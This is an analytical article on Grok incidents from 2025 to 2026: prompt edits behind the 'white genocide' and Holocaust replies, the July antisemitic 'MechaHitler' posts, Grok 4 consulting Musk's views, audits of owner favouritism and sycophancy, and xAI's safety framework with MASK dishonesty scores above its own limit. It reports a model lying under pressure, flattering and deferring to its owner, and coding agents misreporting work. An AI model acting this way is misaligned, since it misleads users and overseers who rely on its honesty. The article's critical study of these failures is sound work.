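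Grok's replies were better evidence. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok, "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that chatbots' answers normally vary at random but that these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so that it came up much more often than intended. A prompt edit was the obvious explanation because it is quick and affects every reply at once. Other methods take far more work. In 2024, Anthropic made its chatbot Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represent the bridge.

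Some replies called the claim highly debated or mentioned that courts had rejected it, while another advised that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted" and recommended "voices like Musk". The replies attracted so much attention mainly because they were irrelevant. If the edit had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed it, and those who did might have taken the answers for Grok's usual view.

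### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the well-documented figure of about six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources and suggested that people might have manipulated it for political reasons. It condemned the genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. But The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

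When a user asked about this the next day, Grok blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025" but still claimed there was "some debate" about exact numbers (Mediaite, *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial*, 2025). Futurism (2025) found another answer in which Grok defended its original response as "nuanced, not skeptical".

It is unclear whether xAI itself gave this explanation. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee* attributes it to the company, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two incidents had the same cause. The explanation may have spread from Grok's own posts.

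Another possible cause is in the official instructions that xAI published that Thursday, where the Associated Press found these lines: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A model that applies this too broadly could easily cast doubt on a death toll because mainstream sources report it. The Decoder also suspected an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, but assumed it was part of the unauthorized edit. If the published lines contributed, restoring xAI's approved prompt would not have removed the problem. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from standard academic sources.

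### xAI's three promises

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, then posted a statement late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared at 9:50 that evening in California, so the statement came less than 43 hours after the edit. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces it in full. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and that this violated its "internal policies and core values". It also admitted that someone had circumvented its code review, the step at which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to make sure that employees couldn't edit them without review, and to set up a team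 to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI began publishing prompts at once, and this put it ahead of most competitors. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text. The repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok account, a feature that explains posts on X, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside programmers. Anthropic also published prompts for its chat products, but the institute found no such openness about the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers.

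However, the published text was not always complete or current. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the repository's history and found that xAI had never published that line, even though it had promised less than two months earlier to let the public review every change. The company still published the corrections it made to Grok 4's prompt a few days later.

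The later evidence is mixed. In April 2026 Willison, in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, called Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry written about a year after xAI created the repository, lists the repository as a source for the chat assistant and the X bot. Willison may have overlooked xAI or no longer trusted its repository to be up to date. We can't tell which from the directory entry, because it shows only that the files exist.

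Outsiders have no dependable way to check that the published prompt is the one in use. They can ask Grok to print its instructions and compare the two, but Grok may invent text or refuse. In July 2025 Grok 4 Heavy, the version for subscribers paying $300 a month, appeared to refuse, though Willison later thought a display fault might be responsible. He recommended publishing the prompts automatically, which would prevent staff from forgetting to upload a new one, but the public would still have to trust that xAI had connected the repository to the live system. Even an accurate repository would not reveal retraining or new filters, one of which may explain the softer answers in April.

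The promise of a mandatory review is the hardest to assess because xAI did not describe the new checks. It could have set up the software to block any prompt that a second person hadn't approved, which would be a real safeguard against another edit like the one in May. Or it could have told employees to follow the existing rule more carefully, which would depend on the same people who had just ignored or evaded it. February's edit, which had reportedly gone through review, suggests that reviewers also have to read changes with some care for the safeguard to work.

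xAI's promise of round-the-clock monitoring was a sensible response to an edit made at 3:15 in the morning. Platformer said that, if xAI followed through, it would be "a rare Elon Musk investment in trust and safety". xAI didn't say how many people would do the monitoring or set a target for how quickly they would act. A monitoring team can shorten an incident but not prevent one, so the antisemitic posts of July don't prove that xAI broke its promise. To judge whether it kept the promise, outsiders would need to know when the team first saw a bad answer and when it intervened. Even with the team, xAI still relies partly on X's users to notice serious incidents.

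### What "unauthorized" means

The word "unauthorized" describes how an edit was made, and Grok would give the same answers if a manager had approved it. xAI's remedy of compulsory review therefore helps the company prevent employees from making changes without approval, but does little to protect users from changes the company approves. For example, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI changes* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI itself instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

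xAI did go beyond procedure when it said that the May edit violated its policies and values. If those policies really forbid anyone to dictate Grok's answer on a political topic, they could restrain the owner as well. But the statement gave neither the text of the policy nor any sign that it applied to Musk. He can approve a prompt change himself or tell the people who review it what he wants. The problem at Twitter had been decisions that the owner made openly and that were authorized by definition, and a second reviewer who works for Musk is a weak check on those.

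In its statement, xAI also did not say who made the edit. It did not directly say that an employee had done it, although its promise to stop "xAI employees" from editing without review implies this. The AI Incident Database's *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) preserves a New York Times headline attributing the change to an employee, and the Associated Press also reported that an employee had made it. Grok's output referred to a "rogue employee". A company may have good reason to protect a junior engineer from public abuse, but xAI could have disclosed the person's role, the text of the edit and how it bypassed review without naming anyone. Engadget noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

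### Whether Musk was involved

This silence encouraged people to suspect Musk. Gizmodo argued that he had a motive, because he had been posting about South Africa and Grok had contradicted him the day before the edit. He also had a record of intervening when a product disappointed him. Gizmodo cited the special boost that Twitter reportedly gave his posts in February 2023, which Musk denies. The early hour of the edit doesn't rule him out, because a flight tracker showed his plane landing that day in Doha, where it was 1:15 in the afternoon when the edit was made. Babuschkin had explicitly cleared Musk in February, but the May statement didn't mention him.

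None of this shows that Musk ordered or made the edit. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and suggested that workers might have seen Grok correcting their boss and tried to tilt it in his favor. The time difference shows only that Musk was probably awake. His public interest in the subject gave him a motive, but every employee could also tell from it what he would like to hear. He also had less need than anyone else to get around a review. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, it replied that "he wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok had no information about the matter, but the argument is reasonable. It is not conclusive, because an owner in a hurry can also tell someone to skip the usual steps.

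The theory of an overeager employee fits both incidents at least as well. Babuschkin described the February edit that way, as a change someone "thought would help", and it shielded Musk. Both known edits favored him, which would be an odd coincidence if employees were making careless changes at random, though users may be more likely to look for edits of that kind. Musk's preferences could have reached the prompt without an order from him, since his staff could read them on X every day.

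## July 2025: Grok's antisemitic posts and the owner's corrections

Both known edits to Grok's instructions in early 2025 had favored Musk, and xAI disowned both. In July, after Musk had publicly complained about Grok's politics, the company deliberately changed the instructions. Two days later, @grok was praising Hitler. xAI blamed a separate, faulty update. That explanation is plausible, but so far only xAI has tested it.

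### Musk's complaints in June

In mid-June 2025 a gunman in Minnesota killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. Fast Company (2025) attributed Grok's next update to the aftermath of the attack. On 17 June, as people on X argued about which side was more violent, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. It added that biased reporting might skew perceptions and that definitions varied.

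Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote, "Working on it," according to Gizmodo (2025). But Gold pointed out in CNN's *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that Grok's statement had been true since at least 2001.

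Four days later, Musk said a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. He said there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data, Axios reported. He asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in the training, meaning claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to The Decoder.

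Retraining on new data would be slow. The plan was also circular, because the model meant to correct human knowledge would have been trained on the same uncorrected text. Somebody would have to identify its errors, and the obvious candidates were Musk, his staff and the users who answered his request.

### The new instructions and the posts of 8 July

xAI took a quicker route first. On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that the company had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over that weekend xAI added new lines to the published prompt. One said Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it had good evidence for them. Another told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

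The early results were partisan. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's answers became far worse. In one widely read thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's floods in Texas. It then hinted that her surname explained her behavior, and when users asked what it meant, it answered with stereotypes about Jews. NPR found that the screenshot appears to come from a video that was on TikTok as early as 2021, and the account Grok had tagged seems to have had nothing to do with the woman. Another user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler",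 after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. Other users got it to write violent rape stories.

xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that day. By the afternoon @grok had stopped posting text and was answering only with images, and then it stopped that too. In the evening the account posted that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that until then xAI had either no filter on hate speech in Grok's public replies or one that didn't work.

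### Reactions, and a defense contract

Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to Reuters reports that NPR cited. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Earlier that year, the ADL had defended Musk when many other Jewish organizations would not. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced on Wednesday that she was leaving, but she didn't say whether her departure was related to Grok.

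The US government did not visibly penalize xAI for the posts. On 14 July the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so xAI was getting no special favor. Officials had probably decided on xAI's contract before 8 July, but they could still have delayed the announcement.

### xAI's explanation

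xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" on the night of 11–12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of @grok, meaning software that prepares what the model receives. The update accidentally brought back "deprecated" instructions, which are old ones that the company had stopped using. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about three o'clock the next afternoon.

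xAI blamed three of the old lines in particular. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. In a friendly thread these instructions might produce nothing worse than slang. In a thread full of antisemites, Grok would match their tone, try to engage them and have permission to offend. According to xAI, this led Grok to ignore its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

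xAI said it had found the lines through ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and rerun it to see which removal changes the result. That is the right experiment for this question, and it seems to be the only one anyone has done with the July text. But xAI's statement included no numbers, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Outsiders also couldn't easily repeat the test, because xAI quoted only the lines it blamed.

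The timing supports xAI's explanation. The published line about politically incorrect claims had been live since the weekend, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, published on the morning of 8 July, was still about bias against Democrats and the media. The antisemitic posts began after Monday night's update and ended when xAI switched off the replies. xAI evidently didn't think the published line was the main cause, because the same permission was in the prompt for Grok 4, released on 9 July. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) expressed surprise at finding it there. Even so, the line may have made the posts worse while the old instructions were active, and xAI didn't say in its statement whether its engineers had tested the two together.

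The old lines came back into use by accident, but somebody at xAI had written them deliberately. The company didn't say when it had used them, why it had stopped or whether they had caused trouble before. It had called the May edit unauthorized, but didn't say the same of the July update. After the May edit, it had promised to review changes to the prompt, but the July text came in through a change to code, so it may have bypassed that review.

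xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. It said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but even if "morning" means just before noon, @grok kept posting for another three hours. Moderators would normally suspend an account that praised Hitler without first working out why it had done so, and xAI could have done the same with its own account.

### Baiting, training data and weak safeguards

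On 9 July, Musk instead emphasised the role of users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Users did try to manipulate it. NPR described neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and the question that produced the answer about Hitler invited that kind of reply. But Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references without any such prompting. People also bait chatbots on X every day, so baiting alone can't explain why Grok's posts were so much worse than usual. Musk's explanation is more convincing as part of xAI's, since an instruction to match a thread's tone would make a chatbot easier to bait.

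*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 1.1 million posts from conversations with @grok between March and early October 2025, supports the idea that Grok copied users' tone. An automated classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely abusive without a cue. Usually someone had asked it to play a character, or had sworn at it and got a reply in the same style. One of the paper's examples dates from 17 March, nearly four months before the update, so Grok could already mirror users then, either because the old instructions were in use or because the model tended to do it anyway.

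The 0.09% figure is nonetheless a misleading measure of the July incident. The collection covers 8 July, yet the classifier found no threats and no attacks on anyone's identity in all seven months. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them, and the absence of any such replies from the data suggests it did. The classifier may also have missed insinuations that contain no slur, such as a remark about a surname.

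Extremist posts on X could have influenced Grok in two ways. xAI says Grok was reading them live, in the threads where users tagged it. They could also have been in its training data. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who worked at Twitter until early in Musk's takeover, on whether looser moderation had made that data more hateful over time. He thought it possible, but said that "without knowing what's in the training data, it's hard to say for sure". A gradual change in the data also wouldn't explain why Grok changed overnight.

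No one appears to have shown that accounts restored under the general amnesty supplied the material for Grok's antisemitic posts. NPR mentions as background that Musk had reinstated avowed white supremacists, but it doesn't trace any of Grok's replies to them. To test the link, a researcher would need a list of restored accounts and the threads in which Grok posted hate on 8 July. X has never published the list, and it has deleted many of Grok's posts. The link is still a guess, though a plausible one, since more extremists on a platform means more extremist threads for a chatbot to join.

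Messing suspected a change in training more than the system prompt, but he was speaking before xAI's apology and knew only about the published line on politically incorrect claims. The posts started and stopped suddenly, which makes new training an unlikely trigger. His other point still stands, because a few sentences about being engaging shouldn't be enough to make a chatbot recommend Hitler. He said that relying on a system prompt to prevent hate speech would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that he would train a model not to produce it, or at least run a detector on its output.

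Musk seemed to agree on 12 July, although the company was then blaming the prompt rather than the model, as The Decoder noted. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler", and that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). Both explanations could be true if the old instructions triggered the antisemitic posts and poor training allowed them to be so extreme. His post is also the clearest public evidence that he worked on Grok's prompt himself, which outsiders could only suspect in May.

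Later tests suggest that Grok's safeguards against antisemitism remained weak after xAI removed the faulty instructions. The ADL tested six AI models in more than 25,000 chats, according to its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The tests ran from August to October 2025. Grok came last with a score of 21, compared with 80 for Anthropic's Claude and 57 for ChatGPT, according to *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*, from the news aggregator Particle. The tests measured how well models recognize and answer hateful content, and a model can do badly at that without producing such content itself. The scores also cover anti-Zionist content, and people disagree about how much of that is antisemitic.

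Independent researchers could at least detect the next prompt change without knowing what it said. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) put the same questions to a chatbot in two batches, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checked whether the batches differed more than chance would allow. They tested Grok 4 with xAI's published prompt and with a copy they had altered to favor conservative Christian views. The method detected the altered prompt in all 37 comparisons that used it and raised no false alarms in the 13 that didn't. But it can react to trivial edits such as typing errors, so someone would still have to read the answers to see whether a change mattered. The researchers had wanted to test the real biased prompt from May, but xAI never released the text.

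### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict?" and told it to answer in one word. Grok displayed a caption saying that it was considering Musk's views. It consulted 29 of his posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo.

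Willison paid for a subscription and saw the same behavior on his first attempt. Grok's visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, with the explanation that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". When the news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonize Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts and presented his opinion as its main answer. The Decoder reported that the technology site TechCrunch saw Grok search for Musk's views when asked about immigration but not when asked about the best type of mango.

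The behavior wasn't consistent. Willison cites another user who asked the same question about Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. These were a few tests by curious users, many of whom demanded a personal opinion, so we can't infer from them how often Grok deferred to Musk in ordinary use.

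Willison found nothing in the prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that Grok had searched for the views of Musk or the company "to align itself with the company". Willison (2025) recorded the fix, a new line in the prompt requiring Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

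If Willison and xAI were right, Musk's opinions were reaching users through Grok's searches of his posts on X, without anyone having edited anything. This kind of influence is harder to control than a direct order, since reviewing every prompt change would not have caught it. xAI deserves credit for acting against its owner's influence. Within a week of release, it told Grok in writing not to rely on him, and it published the text.

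### How much Musk's corrections changed

The best measurement of Musk's effect on Grok comes from The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's developer interface. Each time, they added a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. This let them recreate how Grok would have answered at different times.

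The question about political violence gave the most striking result. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok wouldn't choose a side "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data since 2016 linked the left to more violent incidents. The new instructions had reversed an answer that several studies supported and that Musk had complained about 19 days earlier.

By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. The instructions themselves kept changing:

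| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI permits politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7 July, late evening | An update brings back the old instructions by mistake |
| 8 July | xAI removes the permission and stops @grok's replies |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
| 15 July | xAI brings back an earlier prompt with the permission |

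Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* said those answers had moved left, so the two summaries of the Times analysis don't quite agree. Either way, xAI couldn't shift all of Grok's politics with a few sentences. Some answers did change abruptly. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

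The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that ran without these instructions, and found its answers much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. But the method accounts only for the prompts, so if xAI was also retraining Grok during those months, rerunning old prompts would not recreate exactly what users saw. And 41 questions are too few to say much about any single subject.

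In another case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own main worries, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Because the question has no agreed answer, this was an almost pure case of an owner imposing his own view.

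Musk's correction of Grok closely resembles his treatment of *What Is a Woman?* in June 2023, when he overruled Twitter's staff and they removed their label from the film. Both times he decided a political question in public and got what he wanted overnight. But removing the label affected only one film, and the staff knew exactly what would happen. A line in Grok's prompt can affect every answer on every subject, and nobody at xAI seems to have known in advance what the new lines would do. That is probably why xAI kept reversing itself in July, whereas Twitter never put the label back.

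The evidence of Musk's involvement also differs. At Twitter, he said openly that he was overruling staff about the film. At xAI, he complained and promised a fix, and the prompt then changed, but the company hasn't said who wrote the new lines or who ordered them. This sequence makes it very likely that he influenced the 6 July edit, but it doesn't prove that he chose the words.

### November 2025: Grok flatters Musk

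In November 2025, users shared replies in which @grok ranked Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me".

This was much the same explanation he gave in July, and it is partly convincing, because people who had seen the first few answers were competing to get sillier ones. It doesn't explain why Grok was so easy to push in that direction. To find out, one would have to ask Grok the same questions about other famous people and see whether it was as generous to them. Musk also had little reason to order answers that mainly made him look ridiculous. A model that had picked up a general tendency to favor its owner, as Grok 4 seemed to have done in July, could have produced them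 without an order.

### Audits in 2026

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, made a fair comparison of this kind, though for companies rather than for Musk himself. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 kinds of question. Other AI models rated how favorable each answer was. The researchers tested whether a company's models were more favorable about its own bad news than expected, given how they discussed other companies and how other models discussed the same stories.

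xAI's models were the most biased towards their maker. On a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means the most extreme favoritism possible, they scored 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek's models, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok looking up Musk's views on Israel and Gaza. Asked what a user should do about it, Grok 4.3 answered, "No changes needed," and praised xAI's transparency. The researchers picked that answer because it was unusually favorable, so it isn't typical.

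Finke and Casper couldn't say why the models behaved this way. A company might train its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or it might do so accidentally, for example by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the habit by itself. Musk's personality can't be the whole explanation, since three other companies' models showed a weaker version of the same bias, but it may help explain why xAI's result was about four times OpenAI's. xAI's newest model was the least biased of the three they tested, which may mean the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognizing a test.

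Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether chatbots change their political answers to suit the user. He ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which a scripted user revealed some political views in small talk, asked a question and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberals centrist answers. It also conceded more to climate skeptics than the other systems did. Other systems also treated users differently. OpenAI's system agreed with users on abortion whatever their views, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else.

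Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. He describes Grok 4.3 as significantly more conservative, but says that Grok's average position stayed flat, so the change was mostly in whom it agreed with. A test that gave every user the same identity could have missed that change. Miller reported for Fox News that Musk and xAI promoted a later update as the only "non-woke" platform.

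Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge also produced Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. xAI launched it in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an audit in which four AI models, one of them Grok, judged the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles about members of governments. The audit found that Grokipedia was favorable towards most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less so towards social liberals.

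*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example of how small the differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia can be. Both report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a restrictive abortion law in 2019, but Grokipedia begins the sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text rated Grokipedia's sentence almost certainly supportive of conservatives and Wikipedia's almost certainly not. The added phrase may well be accurate, so the program was measuring emphasis rather than error. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so Grok's choice of emphasis can now reach people who use other companies' chatbots.

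## What xAI has disclosed about safety, 2025 to 2026

The ADL, Finke and Casper, and Timoneda all tested Grok from outside the company. Since August 2025, xAI has also published its own tests, mostly of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Its first full framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. Six days later, xAI published a score well over one of those limits and released the model anyway. The framework now in force has no numerical limits.

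### The draft, the missed deadline and Grok 4

AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. xAI published a first draft of its policy on 10 February 2025. In a version dated ten days later, xAI (2025) said it planned to release an update within three months. The draft applied only to models "not currently in development", which left out Grok 3, released that month.

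The draft was vague about its scope, but it listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, with an example limit for each. The example for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, was 15%, below the 22.1% that expert virologists average. xAI had not settled on these numbers, but it said its safeguards would be "adequate only if" Grok's scores stayed within the limits.

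xAI then missed its own deadline. In *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025), Dataconomy also complained that the draft did not explain how the company would choose and carry out its safeguards. It cited SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, which had called xAI's risk management "very weak". Nobody could enforce a deadline that xAI had set for itself. But missing it meant that xAI had no finished framework when it released Grok 4 on 9 July.

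Grok 4 also had no model card, as Nolan (2025) pointed out eight days later in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for this. They worked for competitors and had an interest in making xAI look careless, but anyone could check whether the card existed. Willison, who works for none of these companies, had made the same complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

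xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) finally appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It does contain such tests, but it doesn't say when xAI ran them. For its next two models, xAI stated that it had done the testing before release. For Grok 4, it said only that the results described the versions "now available". The card therefore can't confirm Hendrycks's reply.

xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt contained the refusal policy. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, the near-perfect refusal scores in the model card do not apply to the Grok 4 that people used in July.

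### How the August 2025 framework works

xAI published the final framework on the same day as the card, at least three months late. Under the heading of malicious use, it concentrates on attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or on critical infrastructure, that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. Loss of control is its other heading.

For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with outside specialists to identify five steps that an attacker would need help with: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters look for requests that match these steps and return a short refusal. This design is sensible because an attacker who fails at one step may never complete the others. The framework had no equivalent for cyberattacks, where xAI relied on Grok's ordinary refusals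 because outside testers had found its models weaker than professional hackers.

The framework sets two limits. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with the nonprofit SecureBio. Its rate of lying on MASK, a public test of honesty, must be below 50%. The six example limits from the draft are gone, though xAI still uses several of the tests to measure capability. The MASK limit was also an example in the draft, and xAI adopted it without explaining why it chose that number.

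xAI calls the two limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". That would normally mean that a model over the limit can't go out. But the framework doesn't require xAI to delay the release, fix the model or tell anyone outside the company. It also allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risk that a test has revealed. The draft contained the same exception, but next to the firm statement about adequate safeguards, which xAI dropped.

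xAI assigns "risk owners" to deal with each risk, but it doesn't name them or say whether they can stop a release. Other promises became weaker between the February draft and the final version in August. xAI first said it would immediately notify the police of an imminent catastrophe and investigate the causes afterward, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do both.

### The honesty limit and Grok Code Fast 1

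MASK tests a model on 1,000 questions, each in three stages. The tester first puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, for example by asking it to defend a client with a claim it has reason to think is false. The tester also asks separately, without the pressure, what the model believes, and then compares the two answers. The model has lied if its belief was consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicted that belief, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie.

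xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a small model that writes software. On the full set of questions, that is about 719 lies, when the framework allowed at most 499. xAI announced the model two days later, in a post reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1*.

The card doesn't mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer everything that isn't clearly forbidden. The company was not seriously concerned, since it didn't expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. That argument about the harm is reasonable, but the framework makes no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. Honesty also matters in programming, and by 2026 xAI had its own test of whether a coding agent claims to have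 done work it never did.

In its August framework, xAI had written that it "directly instructs its models" not to deceive users, through the system prompt. The company's next card, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), repeats this claim in one passage but says in another that the prompt contains no such instruction. Without it, Grok 4 Fast lied on 47% of questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it didn't. With a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The rate without reasoning was over the limit in both cases. xAI recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add the instruction themselves.

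| Model | Release | Card date | Lies on MASK | What xAI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Refusals, hijacking, honesty, flattery, political bias, persuasion, weapons knowledge, hacking |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | The same, minus flattery, political bias and persuasion |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | The same as Grok 4 |
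| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | The same as Grok 4, minus political bias, plus weapons filters |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, modified test | The same as Grok 4, minus political bias, plus overconfidence and simulated sabotage |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, new grading | Coding and office work, hacking, weapons knowledge, jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm, honesty, flattery, "epistemic bias" |
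| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 1.90%, new grading | The same as Grok 4.5, minus "epistemic bias", plus more tests of hacking and biology |

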